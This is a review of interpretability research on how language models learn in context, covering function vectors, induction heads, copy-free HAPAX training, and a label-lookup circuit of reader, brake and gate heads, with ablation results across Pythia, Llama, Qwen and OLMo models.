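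2. Shuffle the answers in a prompt, as in "Greece: Beijing, China: Athens, Egypt:", so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1.
4. Measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

effect of head h = p(answer | shuffled prompt, output of h replaced) − p(answer | shuffled prompt)

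If "Cairo" has a probability of 0.10 after shuffling and 0.16 after the replacement, the effect is 0.06. A head's function-vector score is its average effect over many prompts and tasks. The function vector for a task is the sum of the highest-scoring heads' average outputs on that task:

function vector = Σ (average output of h on the task), over the top heads h

Todd and colleagues used the top 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads and the top 100 of the 5,120 heads in Llama 2 70B. They added the vector at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. Over six tasks, average accuracy changed as follows:

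| Prompt | GPT-J | GPT-J with vector | Llama 2 70B | Llama 2 70B with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples with shuffled answers | 39.1% | 90.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |
| No examples | 5.5% | 57.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures cover only questions that the model answers correctly after ten proper examples, so they show how much of an existing ability the vector restores.

The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J continued 'The word "daily" means' with "every day", but with the English-French vector added, it continued with "tous les jours". The vector is an average over many prompts, so it can hardly contain the translation of one particular word. Adding it in late layers had little effect, which suggests that the layers after it do the translating.

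The vector also encodes more than a list of likely answers. The antonym vector gave 48% accuracy on prompts without examples, while a vector rebuilt to favour the same top 100 tokens gave 5%. Todd and colleagues could sometimes combine vectors by adding and subtracting them. A combined vector reached 60% accuracy at naming the capital of the last country in a list, compared with 32% for ten examples in the prompt. The same method failed for translating the last word.

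Hendel, Geva and Globerson independently found something similar in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023). They took a model's internal vector from a prompt in which an unrelated word, such as "Plum", followed the examples, so that the vector could not depend on the real question. They then gave the model the real question without examples and substituted this vector for its own at the last token in a middle layer. Across 18 tasks and seven models, this preserved about 80 to 90% of normal few-shot accuracy. With neither examples nor vector, the models reached only 10 to 20%.

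In another test, they left the examples in the prompt and inserted the vector of a conflicting task. In one case, the examples showed verbs being changed to the past tense, while the vector came from prompts that added "-ing". The model added "-ing" 95% of the time. On two other pairs of tasks, it followed the inserted vector 77% and 78% of the time. It therefore relied mainly on the vector, although it could still attend to the examples.

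### How a model forms and uses the vector

Hendel and colleagues said they could not explain how a model forms or uses the vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) extracts a separate vector from each prompt, instead of averaging over many prompts, to study how single examples combine.

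*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* gives more direct evidence of how a model uses the vector. The researchers added function vectors to Gemma 2 2B, which had to complete patterns such as ABA without examples. Accuracy rose from 1% to 86%, but only to 13% when they also removed nine "retrieval" heads. Random vectors of the same size did not help. The function vector specifies the rule, but the model needs other heads to produce the token that fits it.

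Heads that respond to the task can also work against the right answer. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, tested candidate function-vector heads in three Pythia models on two kinds of labelling rule. Some heads ("writers") supported the right label, and others ("cancellers") suppressed it. Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six comparisons. In one comparison, removing the writers lowered the right label's advantage by 0.25 nats, removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and removing both left it unchanged. A group of heads can therefore seem unimportant because their effects cancel out. The roles also depend on the task, since one group of cancellers supported correct answers on antonyms.

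### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Yin and Steinhardt compared function-vector heads and induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. They gave each head a function-vector score and an induction score, a version of the prefix-matching score, and took the top 2% of heads on each. In seven models, no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15%.

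However, in most models the function-vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads ranked about as high for function-vector score. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did. But some of the removed heads were also function-vector heads, so the larger drop did not show that few-shot accuracy depended on induction.

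To separate the two, Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablations, first removing induction heads but sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads, then doing the reverse. In each case they replaced a head's output with its average.

| Heads removed | Few-shot accuracy | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, sparing the top function-vector heads | About the same effect as random heads in models above 1 billion weights | Larger effect in models above 345 million weights |
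| Function-vector heads, sparing the top induction heads | Large drop, and a growing gap from induction heads in larger models | Smaller effect, though the gap narrows in larger models |

The two measures thus point to different heads. Few-shot accuracy depends mainly on function-vector heads, while token-loss difference depends more on induction heads.

The comparison is slightly uneven, because the function-vector score measures how much a head helps with few-shot tasks, while the induction score measures attention on random tokens. Heads chosen for helping with few-shot tasks would be expected to matter for them. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this problem by scoring the heads on 26 tasks and measuring the damage on 19 others. Wang's results suggest another reason for caution, because the effects of helpful and harmful induction heads could partly cancel out when the heads are removed together.

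Even so, the result is strong evidence against the broad claim that induction heads carry out most in-context learning in large models, at least if in-context learning includes few-shot learning. It is consistent with the narrower claim that induction heads help a model predict the later tokens of ordinary text, which is what Olsson and colleagues measured.

Todd and colleagues found that some function-vector heads do not behave like induction heads on repeated tokens. This counts against defending the broad claim by classing function-vector heads as induction heads that match by similarity, even though they attend mainly to the answers in the examples.

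### Why smaller models pointed the other way

In the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million weights, removing either kind of head had a similar effect on few-shot accuracy. Function-vector scores were very low in that model, and Yin and Steinhardt suggest it may be too small to develop function-vector heads. Olsson and colleagues had removed heads only from models with at most six layers, where function-vector heads would have been weak or absent. Other researchers had tested larger models but not separated the two kinds of head. Yin and Steinhardt think the choice of measure explains most of the disagreement.

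The two studies disagree even about small models, so size does not fully explain their different results. In models under 160 million weights, removing either kind of head affected token-loss difference no more than removing random heads did. Olsson and colleagues had found that induction heads accounted for almost all of the difference in small models without MLPs. The disagreement may come from the studies' different architectures and ablation methods.

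Besides their standard and looped models, Kapl and colleagues trained a "grown" model. They started it with four layers and repeatedly duplicated a block of layers during training, which spread early induction heads through the model. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores lowered few-shot performance and raised the loss on late tokens more in the looped and grown models than in the standard one. Function-vector heads remained important in all of them. The division of labour that Yin and Steinhardt found may therefore be typical of standard models rather than of every transformer.

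### Heads that change their role

Yin and Steinhardt also examined eight checkpoints of each Pythia model. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, but no function-vector heads turned into induction heads.

One explanation is that induction helps the model learn a more effective mechanism, which later replaces it. This fits the timing but does not explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Another is that function-vector heads combine induction with something else, so their induction scores fall as their attention becomes more varied. If so, function-vector heads with low induction scores should matter less, but removing them substantially reduced performance.

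Testing whether a model needs induction heads first requires changing its training. Checkpoints alone cannot settle the question. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that removing heads from a finished model cannot settle it either, because removal shows only what the model needs at that moment.

### Training without an incentive to copy

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, did this with a method called HAPAX, after the linguistic term for a word that occurs only once in a text. During training, they ignored the model's errors on any token that an induction head could have predicted. More exactly, they masked a token if it and the token before it had already occurred together in the text. Take this sentence:

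```
the red fox saw the red hen
```

The second "red" is masked, because "the red" has occurred before. The second "the" and the word "hen" are not masked, because "saw the" and "red hen" are new. The model still receives the masked tokens as input, but is not trained to predict them.

They trained two models, each with a billion weights, on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with HAPAX, which masked 31.7% of the tokens. By the end, the HAPAX model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower. Only one of its 128 heads ever exceeded a prefix-matching score of 80%, compared with 12 in the normal model, and the abrupt early change did not occur. Having fewer tokens to learn from did not cause these differences, because a model trained with the same number of tokens masked at random repeated 93.5% of sequences correctly at step 5,000. The normal model repeated 93.7%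 correctly at that step, and the HAPAX model 13.3%.

Şahin and colleagues then tested both models on 34 abstractive tasks with five examples each. On some tasks, such as naming a musician's instrument, there are only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears in the examples by chance. They therefore repeated the tests with the right answer kept out of the examples:

| Tasks | Normal | HAPAX | Normal, answer kept out | HAPAX, answer kept out |
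|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and letters (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| World knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation into English (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Whole sentences or passages (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Keeping the answer out of the examples probably gives HAPAX an unfair advantage. Its training seems to have taught it to avoid repetition, since its accuracy at repeating natural text fell over time. Six of its ten strongest prefix-matching heads also suppressed the token they should have copied. When a task has only two labels and every example has the one that is wrong for the test item, avoiding repetition leads to the right answer. In a larger pair of models, with 2.8 billion weights, the HAPAX model classified sentiment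 correctly 28.8% of the time in the standard test but 86.7% with the answer kept out.

The standard test has the opposite bias, because copying raises the score. The word-form and translation tasks give the fairest comparison, since their answers rarely repeat and the scores hardly differ between the tests. HAPAX did better on both sets of tasks, though both models had very low accuracy in translation.

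A stricter version of HAPAX also masked tokens that resembled earlier ones, 52.5% of the total. It reduced repetition accuracy by 89%, but average accuracy on the abstractive tasks also fell, to 10.9% in the standard test and 12.8% with the answer kept out. This could mean that abstractive learning benefits from some copying, or the drop could have occurred because the stricter rule also removed much more of the other training signal.

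### Whether induction heads have to come first

Function-vector heads still formed in the HAPAX models and were still important for abstractive tasks. They therefore don't require many strong induction heads to form abruptly first. Although function-vector heads can start as induction heads in normal training, they don't have to.

HAPAX did not eliminate induction, however, so a few weak induction heads could still have served as a stepping stone. Some heads may also be suited to prefix matching before training. Şahin and colleagues copied the output of a trained layer containing a previous-token head into an untrained model. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the heads that responded most were among the strongest after normal training. Such heads might perform induction early in training and function-vector work later, without the second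 depending on the first.

The two kinds of learning may share an earlier part of the circuit. Removing the two strongest previous-token heads from the normal model reduced its accuracy to almost zero. The HAPAX models' accuracy fell more gradually as heads were removed, perhaps because more heads contributed to it.

The main results come from one training run per condition. Şahin and colleagues trained two more pairs of models from other random starting points, on different hardware and with a different number format, and saw the same general pattern. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) used ten runs of each Pythia model it studied and found that the same ability could emerge at quite different times. Three pairs show that abstractive learning can develop without the abrupt change, but they are too few to rule out that HAPAX delays or speeds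 it up somewhat.

The two measures of in-context learning also diverged during HAPAX training. In the additional runs, token-loss difference rose to about 0.45 nats in the normal models and then settled at 0.42. In the HAPAX models it stayed near zero and then became negative, even as abstractive accuracy improved. When Şahin and colleagues counted only positions that copying could not predict, the normal model showed no sudden jump and the HAPAX model did about as well. The jump that Olsson and colleagues took as the start of in-context learning therefore seems to come mostly from copying.

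The team first tried to suppress induction heads directly, but this worked less well than changing what the model gains from copying. When they penalised the usual attention pattern, the model learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position instead. When they reset strong induction heads to random weights in a smaller model, the model formed about three times as many.

### A different circuit in each phase

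The model has several facts about Egypt stored in its weights and must infer from the examples which one to give. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues built a small version of this problem in *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025), with 64 kinds of item and three tasks. Each task gave every item a fixed, randomly chosen label. The model saw four labelled items from one task and then had to label another item from the same task. It could store all three labels for each item, but it needed the examples to choose among them.

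A transformer with two attention layers, one head per layer and an MLP learned this in three phases:

| Accuracy | What the model uses | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 40% | The new item only | Attends to the new item | Attends to the new item |
| About 75% | The new item and the labels in the prompt | Attends to the labels | Attends to the new item |
| 100% | The new item and the item-label pairs | Joins each item to its label | Attends to the labels |

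In the middle phase, the labels help even though the model does not know which items they belong to. Suppose there are only two tasks, in which item X has the labels 5 and 9, and no two items share a label within a task. If 9 appears among the examples, it must belong to another item, so X has to be 5. Otherwise, the model can only guess between the two. With K items and four examples, expected accuracy is

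accuracy = p + (1 − p) / 2, with p = 4 / (K − 1)

This gives 79% for 8 items and 56% for 32. Models restricted to this circuit matched the formula almost exactly.

This circuit ignores how examples and labels are paired, so it still works when the labels in a prompt are shuffled. Accuracy on shuffled prompts rose when the circuit formed. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that similar circuits explain why random labels reduced accuracy so little in Min and colleagues' experiments. The small-model result shows that this explanation is possible, but not that language models contain the circuit.

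Like an induction circuit, the final circuit first joins each item to its label. The second layer then combines the pairs to identify the task instead of retrieving one label to copy. This would fit the finding that previous-token heads matter for abstractive tasks too. When Minegishi and colleagues used only one task and always included the new item among the examples, the model formed an ordinary induction head in a single phase.

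With two heads per layer, accuracy rose much more smoothly. One head learned to use only the item and the other learned to use the pairs, though the second head's attention still changed abruptly during training. Few-shot accuracy in a language model could therefore improve gradually even if individual circuits form suddenly. In GPT2-XL, labels attended to their own example texts mostly in early layers, and the final token attended to the labels mostly in later ones. The small model showed the same order, but attention patterns alone do not establish that GPT2-XL uses the same circuit.

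Enough examples and a large enough model may not be sufficient for learning an abstract relation. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) found that, in another artificial task, the ability to reason by analogy was very sensitive to the data and to weight decay, and did not improve steadily with model size.

### Data with several levels

Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, asked what kind of data produces both induction heads and function vectors. Their answer is data with several levels of hidden structure. In their small experiment, each sequence had one hidden "global" state and was divided into segments with their own "local" states. Most tokens in a segment depended on its local state, but the last one depended on both:

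p(last token) ∝ α × E₀(global state, token) + (1 − α) × E₁(local state, token)

E₀ and E₁ are tables of probabilities, and α sets how much the global state matters. To predict the last token well, a model must combine evidence about the global state from earlier segments. In a "flat" version, Rohweder and colleagues averaged over the global states, so earlier segments no longer helped. Induction and function-vector scores both rose during training on the hierarchical data but stayed near zero on the flat data. The differences were large and consistent across runs.

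They then trained larger models on two kinds of artificial text. One came from a grammar that built documents out of segments and sentences, with different common words in each document. The other came from an n-gram process, in which each token depends only on the few tokens before it. The grammar-trained model developed both induction heads and function vectors, while the n-gram model developed neither. The grammar-trained model's induction scores followed a similar course to those of OLMo-1B, which was trained on natural text. The team did not measure function vectors in OLMo-1B, to save computation.

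These experiments show that the structure of the data matters, but it is less clear that it has to be hierarchical. In the flat data, distant text contains no information about the next token, so training does not reward using it. The Markov chains of Edelman and colleagues had no grammar or segments, yet models trained on them formed induction heads, because each sequence had its own transition probabilities. A hidden property shared by the whole text may therefore be enough for induction heads. Testing whether function vectors need more levels would require comparing hierarchical and flat data that both reward the use of distant text.

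The timing also differed from Pythia's. In the grammar-trained model, function vectors began to have a much larger effect around step 6,000, just as induction heads emerged. Rohweder and colleagues measured function vectors for whole layers rather than single heads, which could explain part of the difference. But the result suggests that the long gap between induction heads and function vectors in Pythia depends on the training data and is not a fixed delay in every transformer.

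## 2024 to 2026: a full circuit for labelled examples

In small models, an induction head can copy the right label because an earlier head has joined each item to the label after it. *Label Words are Anchors* (2023) proposed a similar mechanism for language models, in which information about each example gathers at its label word in shallow layers and deeper layers read it from there.

Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, divided the process into three steps. The model first summarises each example at the token just before its label, such as the colon in "Label:". It then copies the summary to the label token. Finally, it retrieves the labels whose summaries resemble the new sentence. To test this, they cut the attention connections for each step in Llama 3 8B, which classified 68.6% of sentences correctly with four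 examples:

| Connection cut in every layer | Change in accuracy (points) | Random connections cut |
|---|---|---|
| Example sentence to the token before its label | −30.6 | −1.6 |
| New sentence to the final token | −28.4 | −0.6 |
| Token before the label to the label | −3.4 | −0.2 |
| Labels to the final token | −10.2 | −0.1 |

Every cut did more damage than the random cuts, but the step that stores the summary at the label mattered least. Even with the labels cut off from the final token, the model was about eight points more accurate than with no examples, so it must have had other ways to use the examples. The experiment did not show exactly what a label token stores or what causes the model to use it.

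### One prompt, step by step

Gao and Gao worked out these details for prompts with arbitrary labels. Take the foo and bar prompt that ends with "Nobody ever answered my letters". In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers of 32 heads, their circuit works as follows:

1. In layers 1 to 9, sixteen heads register whether each label has occurred before.
2. In layers 10 to 23, about twenty "writer" heads copy the class of each sentence to its label. The "bar" after the late train now also carries the information that a complaint came before it.
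3. In layers 20 to 23, other heads combine the repeat signals at the final arrow into a "gate", which opens the lookup because both labels have occurred twice.
4. Two heads in layers 22 and 23 record at the arrow that the new sentence is a complaint.
5. In the upper layers, about ninety "reader" heads compare this with the class stored at each label and copy "bar" from the two complaints.
6. About two dozen "brake" heads push against the most recent label, here "foo".
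7. The last six layers turn the result into a higher probability for "bar".

Gao and Gao measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. With twelve examples it averaged about 0.7 nats, so the right label was about twice as probable. They tested the main groups of heads against random heads from the same layers:

| Intervention in Qwen3-4B | Change in margin (nats) | Random heads |
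|---|---|---|
| Patch the two query heads from a prompt whose last sentence has the other class | −0.53, out of −1.33 for the whole change | Less than 0.05 |
| Remove 20 readers | −0.74 | +0.02 |
| Remove 24 brakes | +1.39 | +0.22 |

The earlier patching tests showed that a label's identity reaches the answer through attention values, while the class of its sentence does so through attention keys. The eight most selective readers show the same separation. When the labels were swapped, their values carried 2.16 nats of the effect, while their keys carried 0.56 nats in the wrong direction. When one sentence changed class, their keys carried 0.55 nats, while their values carried 0.10 nats in the wrong direction. This is good evidence for a lookup, because general damage to the model would not affect keys and values in opposite ways.

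The evidence for individual writer heads is weaker. The top twenty together accounted for 64 to 92% of the effect, but none accounted for more than 5%, and removing six of them had no more effect than removing six random heads.

Gao and Gao also tested an odd-or-even rule, which Qwen could not learn from examples. They could not find the relevant class in Qwen's internal vectors. Adding a class signal by hand at both the matching labels and the new item raised accuracy from 50% to 71%, while adding it in only one of these places had almost no effect. The lookup therefore seems to work only for distinctions that earlier layers already represent.

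### How the gate works

Most text contains no labelled examples, so a model that always copied an earlier label would usually be wrong. Readers with nothing to copy put most of their attention on the first position in the prompt, as an induction head does when it finds no match. The share of a reader's attention that goes to matching labels is

share = n × e^L / (n × e^L + (N − n) + r + e^S)

Here N is the number of examples, n is the number whose class matches, L is the score of a matching label and S is the score of the first position. Labels that don't match score 0, and r covers all other positions.

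If two of four examples match, L is 2, S is 4 and r is negligible, the reader puts 21% of its attention on the matching labels and 76% on the first position. The gate mainly lowers S relative to L, by 3.25 nats in one reader. Lowering S by that amount, to 0.75, raises the matching labels' share to 78%.

With one example per class, Qwen gave the right label about 20% of the time, compared with 60 to 80% with two and 96% with six. Gao and Gao found a direction in the residual stream that separated prompts with repeated labels from otherwise identical prompts without repeats. Prompts with repeats measured about +18 along this direction, and those without measured about −21. Removing the sixteen repeat detectors lowered the value for prompts with repeats to about zero, while removing random heads changed it by at most 0.7. The repeat detectors therefore account for about half the separation,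 and Gao and Gao do not know where the rest comes from.

Adding the gate signal to prompts without repeats shifted three readers' attention scores by 1.75 to 3.65 nats, compared with at most 0.2 for a random direction. Its effect on the answer was less clear. At natural strength it raised the margin by 0.25 nats, which could have been chance, and at double strength by 0.78. Removing the signal from the queries of twenty readers eliminated only a quarter to a third of its effect on the answer. The gate does affect attention, but most of its influence on the answer takes routes that Gao and Gao have not identified.

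The gate also varies between models. When no label repeated, Llama-3.2-3B still answered with a label on 67% of prompts, compared with 10% for Qwen. Removing the repeat detectors changed the gate signal in all three models, but Gao and Gao could link this change to the models' answers only in Qwen.

The attention formula, fitted to prompts with twelve examples, was accurate to within 0.1 for 127 of 140 heads. It also worked fairly well on prompts with one example per class, with a median error of 0.07. With eighteen examples the error was 0.15, about twice the limit set in advance. Adding matching examples mostly spread a fixed amount of attention over more labels. In one head, the total attention to matching labels was 18% with six of them and 19% with nine.

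### Why so many heads share the lookup

A single reader can already tell the two classes apart, though weakly. Gao and Gao argue that many heads share the lookup because each has too little influence on the answer. No head directly adds more than 0.2 nats, so a margin of 1.3 nats requires at least

1.3 / 0.2 = 6.5, or seven heads

This explains why there cannot be just one reader, but not why there are about ninety. In a test of the explanation, doubling the output of three strong readers raised the margin by 0.25 to 0.40 nats, while doubling the output of three random heads raised it by at most 0.04. But when seventeen other readers were removed, amplifying the three made up for only part of the loss on one kind of label and almost none on the other. The seventeen must therefore carry some information that the three lack. Removing the seven heads with the largest direct effects also lowered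 the margin by less than predicted, and the drop could have been due to chance.

Removing heads one at a time can miss groups of heads that have weak individual effects. In Llama, no single head changed the margin by more than 0.12 nats when removed. Removing 24 "brakes" (heads that lower the margin) together raised it by 1.90 nats, while removing 24 random heads raised it by 0.12.

To check whether they had found enough of the circuit, Gao and Gao kept the outputs of only the heads they had identified at the final arrow and replaced those of all other heads with values from another prompt. Their first full list of 79 heads preserved about 60% of the margin. After further searches they had 189 of the model's 1,152 heads, which produced a larger margin than the intact model. Random sets of the same size lost most or all of the margin. However, all heads worked normally at the label tokens,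 so the experiment tests how the model retrieves stored information, not how it stores it.

### Heads that counter recency

The readers are biased towards recent labels, which helps to explain why the order of examples matters. Without the brakes, Qwen was biased towards whichever label came last. The brakes offset this bias, but only on average. Reordering the examples left the mean margin unchanged but shifted the margin by more than a nat on half of the prompts.

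Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, found a related weakness when models had to infer a hidden arithmetic operation or the meanings of invented words. One wrong example among several correct ones lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by up to 58. On the arithmetic task, 81% of the answers that Qwen3-4B changed from right to wrong followed the bad example.

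They traced this to early and middle heads that attend too much to certain positions, and to late heads that shift towards the wrong rule. Masking a few of these heads improved performance by over 10%. This supports the idea that heads attend to examples unequally depending on the examples' position. It does not confirm that the brakes exist, because the late heads in this study follow a misleading example instead of opposing the latest label.

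It is unclear how brakes arise in training. Gao and Gao expected fine-tuning on prompts with many examples to strengthen the brakes. But after this fine-tuning, removing the brakes raised the margin by 1.32 nats, less than the 1.44 nats after fine-tuning on prompts with few examples.

### Flipped labels from 0.6 to 8 billion weights

Flipping meaningful labels such as "animal" and "food" makes the examples conflict with the words' usual meanings. To separate the two influences, Gao and Gao split the margin into two parts:

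R = (margin with usual labels + margin with flipped labels) / 2

P = (margin with usual labels − margin with flipped labels) / 2

R is the part that follows the examples and P the part that follows the meanings. With flipped labels, a positive margin (R − P) means that the model follows the examples. In four Qwen3 models, the values in nats were:

| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
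| Margin with usual labels | 2.18 | 3.30 | 5.40 | 6.74 |
| Margin with flipped labels | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| R, following the examples | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
| P, following the meanings | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |
| Total effect of readers | 2.08 | 2.60 | 4.69 | 5.94 |
| Total hold of brakes on meaning | 1.73 | 2.06 | 3.61 | 4.03 |

All four models have readers, brakes and a working gate. In the smallest, the effects of the examples and the meanings are about equally strong and cancel out, while in the largest the examples have the stronger effect. The ability that Wei and colleagues described as emerging with scale could therefore result from a gradual change in the balance between existing parts. A near balance would also fit Krishna Kumar's finding that a Llama model with eight billion weights followed flipped labels about half the time on film reviews, but only 21 to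 28% of the time on four other datasets.

Removing individual heads shows that brakes restrain the influence of word meanings within each model. The explanation of the difference between models is weaker because it relies on quantities that rise together across four sizes. Gao and Gao also screened 640 heads in each of the larger models but only 288 in each of the smaller ones, which could inflate the increase in the totals. A more direct test would be to strengthen the readers or brakes in a small model and see whether it then follows flipped labels.

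Cho and colleagues had suggested another reason for the effect of size. A label's meaning can interfere with the summary of its sentence when the two overlap in the residual stream. Larger models have wider streams, which may reduce both the overlap and the resistance to wrong labels. The two explanations are compatible, and neither paper tests one against the other.

Instruction training multiplied both R and P by about 2.5 in the 4B model, so their ratio barely changed. Gao and Gao had expected only P to rise. The 189 heads found in the original model still did most of the lookup, so instruction training seems to have changed the circuit's strength more than its structure.

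The number of examples may have a similar effect. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Gemma 2 2B used largely the same heads to complete abstract patterns with one example as with ten, but one head contributed eight times as much with ten. Patching these heads' outputs from ten-example prompts into one-example prompts raised accuracy from 17% to 88%.

### Rebuilding the circuit in small models

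Gao and Gao also set the weights of a three-layer, attention-only transformer by hand. When they removed its repeat detector, the readers' attention on the first position rose from 2% to 54%, and the margin fell from 0.83 to 0.39. Adding the gate signal back restored the margin. With each reader's output capped, the margin grew from 0.16 nats with one reader to 2.53 with twenty. The parts are therefore sufficient for the behaviour, but the hand-built network does not show that training would produce them.

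To find out, they trained their transformer with 3.4 million weights from scratch. Each artificial sentence had three words that shared exactly one hidden class, and the labels changed with every prompt. The model learned the task abruptly, between 8,000 and 30,000 steps, much like the small models that learned to label pictures. It stored classes at the labels and read them the way the language models do. However, it needed only one or two readers because each could strongly affect the answer.

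As described earlier, a gate formed only when looking up a label gave the wrong answer on prompts without repeats. The four models that learned under this condition had margins of about 9 nats with repeated labels and 2 without. Pushing the gate signal one way or the other could both close and open the lookup in one run, only close it in another, and only open it in a third. It had little effect in the fourth. The gate signal is therefore only part of what controls the lookup in these models too.

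This experiment shows what kind of training can produce a gate. Similar training could plausibly explain the gate in language models, since copying a label is often wrong in ordinary text, but Gao and Gao did not vary language models' training text.

### The order in which the parts appear

Gao and Gao tested checkpoints of two OLMo-2 language models, with one and seven billion weights, for three abilities:

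| Ability | 1B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a repeated label | Present at the first checkpoint (21 billion tokens) | Present at the first checkpoint (42 billion tokens) |
| Usually withholding a label when none repeats | Appears between 315 and 839 billion tokens | Present at the first checkpoint |
| Choosing the label by class | Never appears | Present by 630 billion tokens |

They conclude that the circuit assembles in this order. The order is plausible, but neither model shows all three abilities appearing in sequence. The smaller model never develops the last one, and the larger model already has the first two at the start. Each result also rests on only 30 prompts, and five or six checkpoints per model are too few to tell whether choosing by class appears as abruptly as it did in the small transformer. Removing the repeat detectors from the trained 1B model made it give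 more labels when none repeated, the opposite of what the account predicts.

### Independent evidence and criticism

Nobody appears to have replicated Gao and Gao's results yet. They studied sentence classification, mostly with two classes, using short labels and usually no more than twelve examples. They found no step that resembles gradient descent, but this is weak evidence about tasks such as linear regression, where the answer is a new number. Bakalova and colleagues suggested that connections between examples, which some of their tasks required, may matter more when individual examples are ambiguous.

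*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) studied label tokens in other models. When all eight examples had the wrong one of two labels, six models answered correctly at most 12% of the time. In Pythia-1B, patching four heads from a prompt with balanced labels restored 88% of the probability the right answer had lost. Removing the heads that seemed to promote the wrong label most did not restore it, which suggests that other heads can do the same work. This is consistent with a lookup shared by many heads, although patching a few was enough to restore the answer.

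Liu also labelled the examples at random with five nonsense words. Four models placed 42 to 67% of the probability on those words and less than 0.2% on the sensible answer, "dog". Three of the five words occurred twice in each prompt, so a gate that responds to repetition would open even though the examples showed no consistent rule. Liu did not look for a gate, so this is only a possible link between the two studies.

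Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) caution in *HeadVis* that a head's behaviour on a narrow task rarely matches its behaviour on text in general. Names such as "reader" and "brake" may therefore describe what heads do on these prompts rather than their usual function. Heads' roles also changed with the task in Gao and Gao's results, where many heads that hardly mattered with arbitrary labels became readers or brakes when the labels were meaningful words.

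*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tested whether standard evidence is enough to assign a role to a head. It covered heads for arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times in three models with seven to eight billion weights. Removing five heads from Qwen2.5-7B damaged the model's answers to time calculations. Restoring the output of one of those heads while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. The heads' outputs also contained readable information about the task.

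This suggested that the head determined which calculation the model performed. Quirke then copied the head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.21 nats, but it rose by 1.34 when the output came from a prompt with the same calculation as the target prompt. The head was evidently carrying general information about the prompt rather than an instruction to add. None of the heads he tested cleanly transferred a calculation to another prompt. He acknowledges that he fully tested only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and task, and that his method might miss some signals that transfer.

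Gao and Gao's evidence partly answers this challenge. Their patches between prompts changed the answer in the predicted direction, while patches from a sentence of the same class moved it by at most 0.06 nats. They also extracted the gate signal from one set of prompts and used it in others. But most of their patches were between prompts that differed in only one sentence or in their labels. The patches are therefore stronger evidence for the role of these heads within a fixed format than for the claim that a head's output would carry the same information into a very different prompt.
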